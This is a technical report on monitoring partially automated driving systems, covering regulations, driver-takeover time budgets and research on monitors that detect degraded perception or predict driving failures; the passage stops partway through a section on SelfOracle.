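# Detecting degraded performance of partially automated driving systems in time to intervene

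## Who watches what in a partially automated car, and how much time there is

A partially automated car steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises it. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are two such systems. The driver might go an hour without touching the pedals, but remains responsible for the driving and has to step in when the car meets something it cannot handle. Stepping in helps only if a person or software has noticed the problem early enough.

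### Level 2 and Level 3

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the scale that regulators and carmakers use to classify automated vehicles, from Level 0 (no lasting automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere). Partial automation is Level 2. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that at this level the system controls steering and speed while the driver monitors the surroundings, which includes detecting hazards and failures of the automation. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system also monitors the road within set conditions, and drivers have to take over only when the system alerts them.

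A Level 2 car and a Level 3 car may follow the same motorway lane equally well, but they differ in who has to notice a problem. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, counts a vehicle as driving itself only when no individual controls it or needs to monitor it, so no Level 2 car qualifies. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approval rules for Level 2 systems, allows only the higher levels to release the driver from the driving task. It also warns that the better a Level 2 system works, the more its driver is likely to trust it and the less closely the driver is likely to supervise.

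### Two monitoring loops

Since both the automation and its supervisor can fail, a modern Level 2 car runs two loops of monitoring.

In one loop, the car checks itself with a runtime monitor, which is software that checks during the drive whether the driving system is reliable. It may look for a blocked camera, a misaligned radar, or an image so washed out that the perception software can no longer find the lane. Regulation 171 requires an active Level 2 system to detect such failures when they affect safe operation.

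In the other loop, the car monitors the driver. Ford's version uses a camera on the steering column to track gaze and head position. If the driver looks away from the road for more than five seconds straight, the car shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, it adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop.

Level 3 cars also have both loops, but the driver loop has an easier task. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the United Nations' rules for Level 3 lane keeping, requires the car to check whether the driver is available, and a driver who is watching a film can be available. The car must detect at least two separate signs of availability, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it must warn the driver at once, and if the warning continues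 for 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over. A Level 2 monitor must determine whether the driver is supervising, which is harder to tell from a face. UNECE concedes that current systems detect physical signs and cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road.

"Disengagement" is a confusing term because people use it for both loops. Driver disengagement means the driver has stopped supervising with eyes, hands or mind. System switch-off means the automation has stopped controlling the car, either by itself or because the driver acted. Industry reports often call a switch-off a disengagement, and the NTSB uses "disengage" for both drivers and BlueCruise. Either event can happen without the other. An attentive driver who brakes for a hazard switches the system off. A driver absorbed in a phone is disengaged while the system runs normally, and if the system then switches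 itself off, nobody is driving.

UNECE uses separate terms for the system, which can be "off" or in "stand-by" mode, and for the driver. But it defines driver disengagement as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, decide and intervene. Read literally, this definition excludes a daydreaming driver whom the camera has classified as attentive. Safety depends on the driver's actual state, and any difference between that state and the car's estimate is an error of the driver-monitoring system.

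### Four kinds of trouble

**Degradation** is a fall in the quality of perception or control below what the system normally achieves. Low sun in a camera lens is a typical cause. Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added software to recognise when their view has deteriorated. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed crashes in glare and in airborne matter that blocks the view. It found that the software had failed to detect the poor visibility, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, NHTSA's investigation was still running in October 2026 and covered about 3.2 million cars.

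**A design limit** is a situation that engineers did not build the system to handle, so the system fails even though it is working as designed. For example, above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control that manages speed for BlueCruise in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E does not slow for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this because the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, and braking hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit.

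**Leaving the operational design domain** means going outside the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for, such as types of road, speeds and weather. Ford permits hands-free BlueCruise only on certain mapped highways, which it calls Blue Zones, and only up to 80 mph. When the driver accelerates past 80, the car changes to a mode that requires hands on the wheel. A speedometer and a map are enough to detect when the car crosses these limits. Other limits, such as a certain density of fog, are much harder for a car to measure.

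A car can be inside its domain and still meet a situation beyond its design limit. For example, a Mach-E doing 75 mph on a Blue Zone road is inside its domain, but its cruise control will not brake for a stopped car in its lane.

**A silent failure** is any failure of the automation that occurs without a warning to the driver. Glare, a design limit or an unnoticed exit from the conditions the system was designed for can each cause one. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's records in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. If the system gives no alert when this happens, the driver sees the car continue as before.

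These distinctions matter because a monitor built for one kind of trouble can be useless against another. A degradation monitor measures some property of the sensor data or of the software's internal signals and raises an alarm when the measurement drifts from its normal range. At a design limit, there may be no drift. With a clean lens and in clear air, a Mach-E's sensors might detect a stopped car, but the cruise control would still hold its speed because the decision not to brake comes after perception. When a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car in San Antonio, Texas, in 2024, the NTSB ruled out both weather and mechanical defects as factors, so a monitor designed to detect glare, dirt or broken parts would probably not have raised an alarm.

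Detecting a design limit requires a different test, which compares the current situation with a list of what the system cannot do. For the Mach-E, the rule would be to warn the driver if the car is above 65 mph and something stationary is in its lane. But applying this rule requires distinguishing cars from overpasses, and the difficulty of doing so is what led Ford to set the limit.

### The time budget

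From the onset of a problem, a fixed amount of time remains before harm. Detection, warning, driver response and manoeuvre all have to fit inside it:

detection delay + warning delay + takeover time + manoeuvre time ≤ time to harm

The detection delay runs from the onset to the monitor's alarm. The warning delay runs from the alarm until a light, sound or vibration reaches the driver. Takeover time runs from then until the driver's first effective steering or braking. Manoeuvre time is how long before the harm that steering or braking must begin in order to prevent it. Lead time, the interval between a monitor's alarm and the event it anticipates, equals the time to harm minus the detection delay, so it has to cover the warning delay, takeover time and manoeuvre time. A driver who is watching the road can respond without the monitor, in which case takeover time starts when the failure becomes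 visible.

Researchers who study takeovers often use "time budget" more narrowly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) measures the budget from the car's request to take over and proposes setting it to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. This definition makes sense for Level 3, where the car normally issues a request. At Level 2, much of the danger comes before any request, so the budget has to be measured from the onset of degraded performance.

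Take a car that travels at 33.4 m/s (74.7 mph, the speed recorded in the San Antonio crash) towards a stopped car in its lane. Assume a takeover time of 2.5 s and braking at 1 g, or 9.81 m/s². The distance needed is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 33.4 × 2.5 + 33.4²/(2 × 9.81) ≈ 84 m + 57 m ≈ 140 m

At 33.4 m/s the car covers 140 m in 4.2 s. The warning must therefore reach the driver about 4.2 s before the car would crash, even if the car's systems add no delay.

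Braking takes 3.4 s but uses only 1.7 s of the time budget, because time to harm is calculated as if the car kept its speed. At full speed, it would cover the 57 m braking distance in 1.7 s.

Most of the simplifications in this calculation understate the requirements. It assumes a dry, level road, good tyres, and full braking force from the first instant, but few drivers brake at 1 g without hesitation. United Nations Regulation 157 classes any system braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and sets a target maximum of 4 m/s² for a car that is stopping because its driver has not responded. At these lower braking rates, with the same 2.5 s takeover time, the requirements grow as follows.

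| Braking | Braking distance | Total distance | Warning needed before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.81 m/s² (1 g) | 57 m | 140 m | 4.2 s |
| 5 m/s² | 112 m | 195 m | 5.8 s |
| 4 m/s² | 139 m | 223 m | 6.7 s |

The takeover time is also an assumption. It is close to the 2.72 s average of study means that Liang and colleagues cite, but individual times vary widely, with a long tail of slow responses, and each extra second adds another 33 m. The sum may also overestimate the distance needed, because it ignores steering. A driver with a free lane alongside may be able to swerve around the stopped car after it is too late to brake.

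A short delay in the warning can lead to a high-speed impact because a car that brakes steadily loses less speed in the first half of its braking distance than in the second. Halfway along, it still has about 71% of its original speed. If the warning in the 1 g case comes one second late, the driver has about 23 m left to brake instead of 57 m, and the car hits at 25.6 m/s (57 mph), more than three quarters of its original speed.

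BlueCruise gives its first distraction alert after the driver has looked away continuously for five seconds. At 33.4 m/s the car covers 167 m in that time, which is more than the total distance needed for takeover and braking. A driver could look down when the stopped car is 160 m away and reach it before any distraction alert sounds. A timer of that length can break a habit of inattention over a long drive, but it cannot be relied on to alert the driver during a particular glance in time to avoid a crash.

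### Faults, and failures without a fault

Vehicle electronics engineers have long worked with a similar time limit. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The time to detect the fault plus the time to react to it must fit within that interval. In the inequality above, the interval corresponds to the time to harm, the detection time to the detection delay, and the reaction time to the remaining terms.

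The Level 2 case is harder for two reasons. First, a chip can detect a short circuit and cut the power to a motor in milliseconds, but a human takes seconds to react, and the time varies from person to person. Second, the interval assumes a fault, meaning that something in the car has broken or gone wrong. A camera facing the low sun has not broken, and a cruise control that ignores a stopped car at 75 mph is working as specified.

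ISO 21448 covers this second group under the name "safety of the intended functionality". These hazards arise from an incomplete specification or inadequate performance, even though every component works. Such a weakness may have no effect until a triggering condition occurs, such as glare or a stationary car approached at high speed. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver treating a Level 2 system as if it needed no supervision. The time budget can be calculated in the same way, starting from the triggering condition, but detection differs because a self-test that compares a component with its specification cannot reveal a weakness in the specification itself. Engineers then have to find the triggering conditions beforehand through analysis and testing, and some will be discovered only on the road.

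### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can miss a problem or raise a false alarm. A miss occurs when harm follows and no alarm came early enough for the driver to intervene. For a driver who needed 4.2 s, an alarm 1 s before the harm is a miss. A false alarm occurs when the monitor sounds an alarm and nothing is wrong.

Most monitors compute a score that indicates trouble and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The score tends to climb as a real problem develops, so a lower threshold catches the problem earlier and leaves the driver a larger share of the time budget. But shadows, spray and odd-looking vehicles also make the score fluctuate in ordinary driving, so a lower threshold causes more false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays warnings of real problems, while better sensors or software can reduce both the false alarms and the delay.

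The Mach-E's automatic emergency braking, which is separate from its cruise control, has no 65 mph cut-off, but it acts only when radar and camera together give high confidence that the object is a real hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect systems of that generation to reach such confidence about a stationary car at high speed and at night. Ford also pointed out that the chance of picking the wrong target rises with distance, and higher speeds force a system to decide at longer distances. In the worked example, a system has to decide at 195 m instead of 140 m to leave room for braking at 5 m/s². The decision comes 1.6 s earlier and is based on weaker evidence.

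False alarm rates mean little without a unit. If a monitor checks ten camera frames per second and wrongly flags one healthy frame in a thousand, it gives 36 false alarms per hour, assuming the errors are independent. Real emergencies are also rare. If one occurs every 1,000 hours, a monitor that never misses and gives one false alarm per hour is right about once in every thousand alarms, and few drivers would keep listening to it. Early warnings carry some of the same risk. Liang and colleagues cite research in which drivers could mistake a very early request for a false alarm and might not respond.

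### What the rules guarantee

Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. It originally limited Level 3 lane keeping to 60 km/h; amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation centres on the transition demand, the car's request that the driver take over. The car keeps driving after making the request and must escalate the warning within 4 s. If the driver does not respond, the car waits until at least 10 s after the request began, then starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill.

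Those 10 s are the minimum time the car must wait before it begins to stop itself, and a hazard may still appear with less warning. For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to wait, brake and stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, with braking at 4 m/s², that means about 19 s and 520 m of notice, unless the car slows down during the wait. For an unplanned event, such as a load falling from a truck, the regulation requires the request only once the car detects the event. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop at once, and the regulation allows for the possibility that it no longer meets the normal requirements. The Level 3 driver is protected in the meantime because the car must keep responding to what happens on the road. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it operates,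 and it must make an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent.

UNECE Regulation 171 gives the Level 2 driver no such period. The system "shall aim to" detect when it reaches its boundaries, a phrase the regulation reserves for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. The manufacturer may declare boundaries that the car cannot detect at all, provided it satisfies the approval authority that the car remains safe. When the car recognises an approaching boundary, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time", which the regulation does not define in seconds. If the car fails to recognise the boundary, the driver gets no warning. Neither regulation applies in the United States, where the NTSB found that no minimum federal safety standard covered BlueCruise or its supporting functions when Ford built the Mach-Es under investigation.

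In January 2026, a UNECE working party endorsed new rules that let Level 2 cars begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026). The rules allow this with hands off the wheel on motorways and with hands on the wheel on all roads, including city streets. An April 2026 proposal to amend Regulation 171, which GlobalAutoRegs lists under *UN R171* (2026), covers such manoeuvres away from motorways and would also strengthen monitoring of driver disengagement.

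## Tests of monitors that watch the sensors and the perception software

A moving car has no independent record of what is on the road, so a runtime monitor has to judge perception from indirect evidence. It can measure image quality, compare sensors, look for objects that vanish implausibly, or measure how far an input differs from the training data. It can also use a model trained on past errors to predict when new ones are likely.

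### Dirt, glare, fog and rain

A neural network can detect dirt on a lens from the camera image alone by labelling every pixel as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. The car can then raise an alarm when opaque patches cover too much of an important region, such as the lane ahead. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) compared nine such networks on WoodScape, a set of images from dirty car cameras released by the supplier Valeo. The best network labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly. An earlier Valeo method, which classified blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, had reached 87.4%, but on a larger, mostly unpublished dataset.

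Faulty labels make the 94% hard to interpret. Among the 5,000 public images, Beránek and colleagues found 685 with an obvious annotation error and about 1,375 with inconsistent use of the transparent and semi-transparent classes. The original split also put neighbouring frames of the same scene into both the training and the test images, so a network could score well by memorising scenes. The researchers made a new split to prevent this but did not correct the labels in the test images. The false alarm rate is also hard to predict from a pixel score, because it depends on how much dirt a carmaker decides should trigger an alarm, where and for how long.

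Real images of bad conditions rarely come with a measured severity, so researchers often add the damage themselves. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), for example, paints dirt onto ordinary driving images at three levels. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, used the same approach for twelve degradations, including fog, rain, snow, glare, blur and a blocked lens. A network estimates the severity *s* of each one from a single image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines them into a health score:

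*H* = ∏ (1 − *s*ᵢ)^*k*ᵢ

The exponent *k* is larger for degradations that Aher considers more dangerous. Because the terms multiply, one severe degradation can bring the score close to zero even when the other eleven are absent. The monitor warns when *H* falls below 0.8. Glare, which has an exponent of 1.65, triggers the warning at a severity of about 0.13.

Aher degraded images from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, in severity steps of 0.1 and ran the object detector YOLOv8 on them. Aher counted the detector as having failed once its accuracy score dropped by 20%. It failed in seven of the twelve degradations, and in all seven the monitor warned before the failure, by an average of 0.47 severity units.

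The lead was 0.5 severity units for both fog and a blocked lens, but how much time that gives the driver depends on how fast the severity rises. The driver gets five minutes if fog thickens steadily from nothing to the maximum over ten minutes, but no time if a truck throws mud over the whole lens between one frame and the next.

The monitor also raised alarms for the five degradations in which the detector never reached the failure threshold. The formula makes this nearly unavoidable because the health score is zero at a severity of 1, whatever the exponent, so any monitor that estimates severity well will eventually raise an alarm. One of the five was glare. NHTSA considers Tesla's camera-based system to degrade significantly in glare, so synthetic glare may not represent low sun well.

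Without further training, the monitor recognised the weather in real photographs of fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, the average of its success rates across the classes. Aher gives no false alarm rate for ordinary driving in clear weather.

Image checks can miss software faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera failure in which the system keeps repeating the last good frame. An image check would miss this fault because the repeated frame is clean. A check of the frame's timestamp would catch it, and another sensor might too.

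### Comparing sensors

Radar measures distance and speed from radio echoes, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. A cross-check matches the objects that each sensor detects and raises an alarm when their positions, sizes or types differ by more than a set tolerance. When the sun blinds a camera, radar still detects objects that the camera misses, and this mismatch triggers the alarm.

The comparison can also use raw measurements. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) calculates the radar echo that a vehicle predicted by an AI model should produce, then measures how far the real echo differs. This can expose a phantom vehicle or one predicted in the wrong place, but not a vehicle that the model missed entirely, because there is then no prediction to test.

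Cross-checks work best when the sensors fail independently, but Possenti and colleagues point out several cases in which they don't. A software delay can corrupt the data before the comparison. A crack in a lens can let in moisture, and the resulting scatter can look like ordinary clutter. A knocked sensor mount shifts the apparent position of every object, while each sensor on its own appears to work normally. The comparison can reveal that shift, but giving more weight to the sensor that seems better cannot correct it.

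Disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is faulty. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from the previous moments and the car's own motion, then suspecting whichever sensor departs further from the prediction. The monitors in Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone's *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) run many consistency tests between parts of the perception software and look for the smallest set of faults that would explain the results. If modules A and C agree with each other but not with B, the simplest explanation is that B is wrong, though A and C could share an error. In realistic simulated scenarios with Baidu's Apollo software, the monitors gave enough notice to stop the vehicle before an accident.

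### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines voting with a fallback. Several AI models use different sensors to produce separate lists of objects. A "function monitor" compares the lists inside a safe zone around the car, and a majority of models must confirm each object. The system drops a model that disagrees with the majority.

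An "anomaly monitor" checks for scenes unlike the training data. When it finds one, the car is supposed to switch to a simpler method without machine learning. That method groups lidar points into clusters and fits shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian.

The researchers staged two scenes in a parking lot with a Volkswagen ID.3. In one, they put a box with a car poster on it in the ID.3's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model did not assign it to any vehicle class. When the box entered the safe zone, the function monitor detected the mismatch and triggered an emergency stop. Because the test car had only two models, no majority was possible, and the monitor had no basis for choosing between them.

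In the other scene, a person lay on the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. The researchers then retrained the perception model on that recording. When they repeated the scene, the model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. Because the second run used the same scene as the retraining, it does not show that the model would recognise a different person lying on a different road.

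Aslam and colleagues describe the tests as qualitative and report no detection rate, false alarm rate or delay. They tested each monitor separately and did not validate the switch to the fallback method.

The design would also need changes for a Level 2 car. The design's safe zone is based on braking distance plus a tolerance, which suits a car that brakes by itself. A human driver also needs distance to take over. In the earlier example at 33.4 m/s, the models would therefore have to agree on objects 140 m away, which produce fewer lidar points and cover fewer camera pixels than closer objects.

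### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views or run several models on the same image, but it cannot check the cameras against another type of sensor. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA reports that the company introduced its degradation detection as part of that change.

The argument for radar or lidar is that they measure the world by different physical means. Glare that washes out a camera image does not affect a radar echo, whereas a camera-only car has to use the washed-out image itself to estimate how badly its vision is impaired. In the Tesla crashes where FSD lost or never detected the vehicle ahead, if a radar had still registered that vehicle, its reading would have conflicted with the camera's output. A radar used only as a check also doesn't have to be good enough to drive by.

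Supporters of camera-only systems can reply that radar cannot replace the camera, which is cheap and reads lane markings, signs and brake lights at high resolution. A car that has lost its camera cannot carry on normally with radar, so the money may be better spent on the camera. Radar also adds errors, such as ghost vehicles caused by reflections. When the camera and radar disagree, the system must either ignore a possible obstacle or risk braking for nothing. Ford chose not to let the Mach-E's cruise control brake for stationary cars at high speed, even though the car has both sensors.

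Tesla's approach is to improve the camera. In April 2025 it said that a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates degradation from glare. At the time of its March 2026 report, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

The case for radar is stronger for glare. A better camera is blinded less often, but it does not give the car an independent way to detect when the camera is blinded. Radar adds much less at design limits like the Mach-E's, because the car would still have to tell a vehicle from an overpass.

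### Objects that vanish

A car's tracking software predicts where each vehicle should be in the next frame. If a truck 40 m ahead disappears from the detector's output, with nothing blocking the view and no exit nearby, the detector has probably missed it. A monitor can raise an alarm when a vehicle stays missing in this way for a set number of frames.

The waiting period filters out brief flicker, but it leaves less time to intervene. At ten frames per second, a rule that requires five missing frames adds half a second, or 17 m of travel at 33.4 m/s. The method also can't catch objects that the software never detected, such as a stopped car that comes into view around a bend.

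Monitors can apply the same idea to a whole sensor. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) describes a vehicle that locates itself by lidar and switches to radar when smoke interferes. A trained model reconstructs the expected lidar features, and the monitor reacts when the reconstruction error keeps growing. In clear air, the error fluctuated but stayed mostly below the threshold. In one smoke run, the growing error triggered the switch. In another, through a round tunnel, a separate rule for stale lidar measurements triggered it. The tests covered locating the vehicle, not finding obstacles.

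### Unfamiliar images and missed people

Novelty detection compares an input with the training data. One common method represents each image as a list of numbers taken from inside the perception network, then measures its distance to the nearest training images. The monitor raises an alarm if that distance is larger than for nearly all familiar images. This can catch an overturned truck or a type of vehicle that was missing from the training set.

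But a detector can easily spot a truck with a novel paint scheme and miss a pedestrian in dark clothes on an ordinary street. To measure how much this matters, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran YOLOv8 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. They then tested whether monitors could separate unsafe images from safe ones.

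The monitors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random unsafe image as more suspicious than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Three novelty methods scored between 0.525 and 0.543. Measuring novelty was almost useless for finding the photographs in which the detector missed people, because those photographs looked much like its training data.

The researchers' own monitor, trained on safe and unsafe images, scored 0.929. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and treats a mismatch as a sign of danger. When the monitor's threshold was set for a 5% false alarm rate per image, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% across all images.

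Novelty was more informative on unfamiliar types of image, such as cartoons, sketches and paintings, where the best novelty method averaged 0.689 and the trained monitor 0.803. In rain, snow and fog, the trained monitor raised the share of people found by only 5.3 percentage points, from 66.1% to 71.4%. The tests used still photographs, mostly of scenes that a car would never meet, so the figures do not apply to driving. The near-chance result on familiar images is still a serious problem for novelty detection, because a car spends most of its time in familiar scenes.

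### Confidence scores and learned error prediction

A detector attaches a confidence score to each object it reports, and the simplest uncertainty check raises an alarm when that score is low. However, an object the detector missed may have no score. In Aher's tests, YOLOv8's confidence closely followed its accuracy (correlation 0.90) but gave no warning before the detector failed.

Another approach trains a monitor on the detector's past errors. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) learned rules that engineers can read and inspect. Under one such rule, perception might count as reliable on a city street in clear daylight with a certain image contrast. The rules cover only conditions that the car can measure, however.

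Other monitors use the detector's internal activity. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested one on nuScenes, a set of 20-second driving recordings with labels every half second. The monitor summarises the activity inside a lidar detector over four labelled frames and predicts whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. The test set had 6,019 frames, and the detector had missed something in 15% of them.

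The monitor's AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used single frames and 0.617 for a novelty score. The detector's own confidence scored 0.436, which is worse than chance. The researchers think this is because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, which raises the top confidence score.

The table shows what an AUROC of 0.704 would mean in use. The first two columns are reported results. The others are estimates based on two frames per second, the same share of errors as in the test set, and a separate alarm for every flagged frame.

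| Error frames caught | Good frames wrongly flagged | False alarms per hour | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 1,460 | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 3,060 | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 3,920 | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 4,630 | 18% |

A real car would merge consecutive alarms, but that would not make them much more informative. At the 95% setting, an alarm raises the chance that the detector has missed something only from 15% to 18%. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as one input to a larger safety system. *LFA* (2026), which applies a related method to camera detectors, suggests that such predictions could trigger takeover requests, but drivers would soon ignore the requests at the false alarm rates in the table.

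It is hard to say why the monitor for COCO photographs did so much better, because the images, detectors and definitions of an error all differ. The detector is also more likely to miss someone in a crowded photograph, so the monitor may have done well partly by recognising crowds. Access to the network's internals may matter less than it seems. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, found that a driving model's ordinary outputs predicted its errors at least as well as its internal features.

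### Whether the driver could still act

Computing time is a minor part of the detection delay. Aher's monitor takes 2.3 ms per image on a powerful graphics card, and the final stage of the nuScenes monitor takes 0.16 ms. Neither experiment measured the whole delay in seconds.

Yatbaz and colleagues trained a version of their monitor to predict errors in later frames. Its AUROC was 0.692 for the current frame, 0.687 for 1.5 s ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 s ahead. Many errors persist across frames, so the monitor can be credited with predicting an error that has already begun, such as when the detector has been missing a parked car for a second and continues to miss it. The researchers caution that these results do not give a warning time before an error starts.

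The 50 m corridor is also short. With a takeover time of 2.5 s, a driver can stop within 50 m only from speeds up to about 55 km/h when braking at 1 g, or about 44 km/h when braking at 4 m/s². At 33.4 m/s (120 km/h), the car covers 50 m in 1.5 s, so it would hit a stopped vehicle at that distance before the driver began to brake. A monitor for motorway driving would have to find missed objects almost three times as far away, where they are harder to detect.

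None of these experiments included a driver who had to respond to the alarm. Most replayed recordings or still images, so an alarm could not change what happened next. A driver would also need to know what the alarm meant. Aher's monitor can mark the degraded part of the image, but the nuScenes monitor indicates only that the detector has probably missed something, not where. The driver would have to search the road for it, which would add to the takeover time.

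## Tests of monitors that predict a driving failure

A car can drive dangerously even when its perception and planning each work tolerably well. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) used simulation to look for crashes and near-crashes by openpilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance software, and found some that arose from the interaction between perception and planning, especially in direct sunlight. In the example analysed, neither part failed catastrophically, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem. Some monitors therefore assess the driving itself to estimate whether the car is about to do something dangerous.

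### Measured and expected motion

The simplest check compares how the car moves with how it should move. Engineers call the difference a residual: the measured motion minus the motion that a model of the car predicts from its commands. For turning at low speed, the model is

expected yaw rate = *v* tan *δ* / *L*

Yaw rate is how fast the car rotates, *v* is its speed, *δ* is the commanded angle of the front wheels and *L* is the distance between the axles. A car with *L* = 3 m, travelling at 10 m/s with a commanded angle of 0.03 radians (1.7°), should rotate at 0.10 radians per second. If its gyroscope measures 0.06, the residual is −0.04. A weak steering motor or sliding tyres could explain this. Comparing the commanded wheel angle with the measured one helps to distinguish an actuator fault, such as the weak motor, from a slippery road.

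Crosswinds, sloping roads and heavy loads also produce residuals in a healthy car, so a monitor usually reports a fault only after the residual has stayed above a threshold for some time. The larger limitation is that a residual shows only whether the car carried out its commands. A Mach-E that holds 75 mph as it approaches a stopped car is carrying out its commands, so the residual stays near zero.

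Deviation from the lane centre is a more direct measure of whether the car is leaving its lane, but it develops late. In a lane 3.6 m wide, a car 1.9 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side. If an alarm sounds when the car is 0.4 m off centre and drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s, the car will cross the line 0.9 s later. An alarm at 0.2 m would give 1.3 s, but cars wander that far in ordinary driving. The measurement also depends on the software identifying the lane markings correctly. If it mistakes a seam in the tarmac for a marking, it can measure the car as perfectly centred while the car leaves the real lane.

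### Unstable plans and second opinions

Most automated driving software plans a path for the next few seconds and revises it several times a second. A monitor can compare where successive plans place the car at the same future moment. Suppose one plan puts the car in the left lane three seconds from now, and a plan made half a second later puts it in the right lane at that same moment. Such a jump may mean that the software has no stable interpretation of the scene, or that a pedestrian has just stepped out and the new plan is correct. The comparison also can't detect an error that stays the same from one plan to the next.

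Another approach runs a second driving system alongside the first and measures how much they disagree. *Arguing Machines* (2017) did this with Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and a separate neural network that estimated the steering angle. It used 420 hours of Autopilot driving and 6,500 switch-offs in which the driver chose or was forced to take back control. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, reports that disagreement between the two systems predicted switch-offs five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy.

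If all 6,500 switch-offs fell within those 420 hours, drivers took over about once every four minutes. Few of these takeovers can have been emergencies, so the 90% measures how well the method anticipates a driver's decision to steer, which is much more common than a crash. Kuhn adds that the method needs two different systems that both drive well, and that they are not guaranteed to disagree when one is wrong.

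### Labelling the frames before a failure

A learned predictor needs examples of driving that led to failure and driving that did not. A recording shows when the car hit something but not when things began to go wrong, so researchers usually label frames by the clock. If the failure happens at time *t*_f, the label for a frame at time *t* is

*y* = 1 if 0 ≤ *t*_f − *t* ≤ *W*, and 0 otherwise

With a window *W* of 2 s, a frame 1.9 s before a crash counts as dangerous and a frame 2.1 s before it counts as safe, although the two may look the same. An alarm at 2.1 s then counts as a false alarm. The opposite error occurs when a pedestrian steps out 1 s before impact, because the first half of the window counts as dangerous but may contain no sign of danger.

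*DRARL* (2025) uses the behaviour of other road users to identify when the cause of a takeover began. It samples 1,000 possible future states for each road user and looks for behaviour that departs from them. In one case, the cause began when a pedestrian who was expected to yield sped up. The method is better suited to unexpected events outside the car than to errors that build up in the car's own software.

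Crashes are rare on real roads, so researchers often count driver takeovers as failures instead. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that because human supervision is imperfect, such data includes false failures and misses real ones. A cautious driver takes over when the car would have coped. If an inattentive driver doesn't take over at a dangerous moment, the predictor learns to treat that moment as normal.

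### SelfOracle

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided the need for examples of failure. Their monitor, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. They trained it only on images from normal simulated driving in sunshine, so it rebuilds such images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original image, *x*, and those of the rebuilt one, *x*′:

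*e* = (1/*N*) ∑ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

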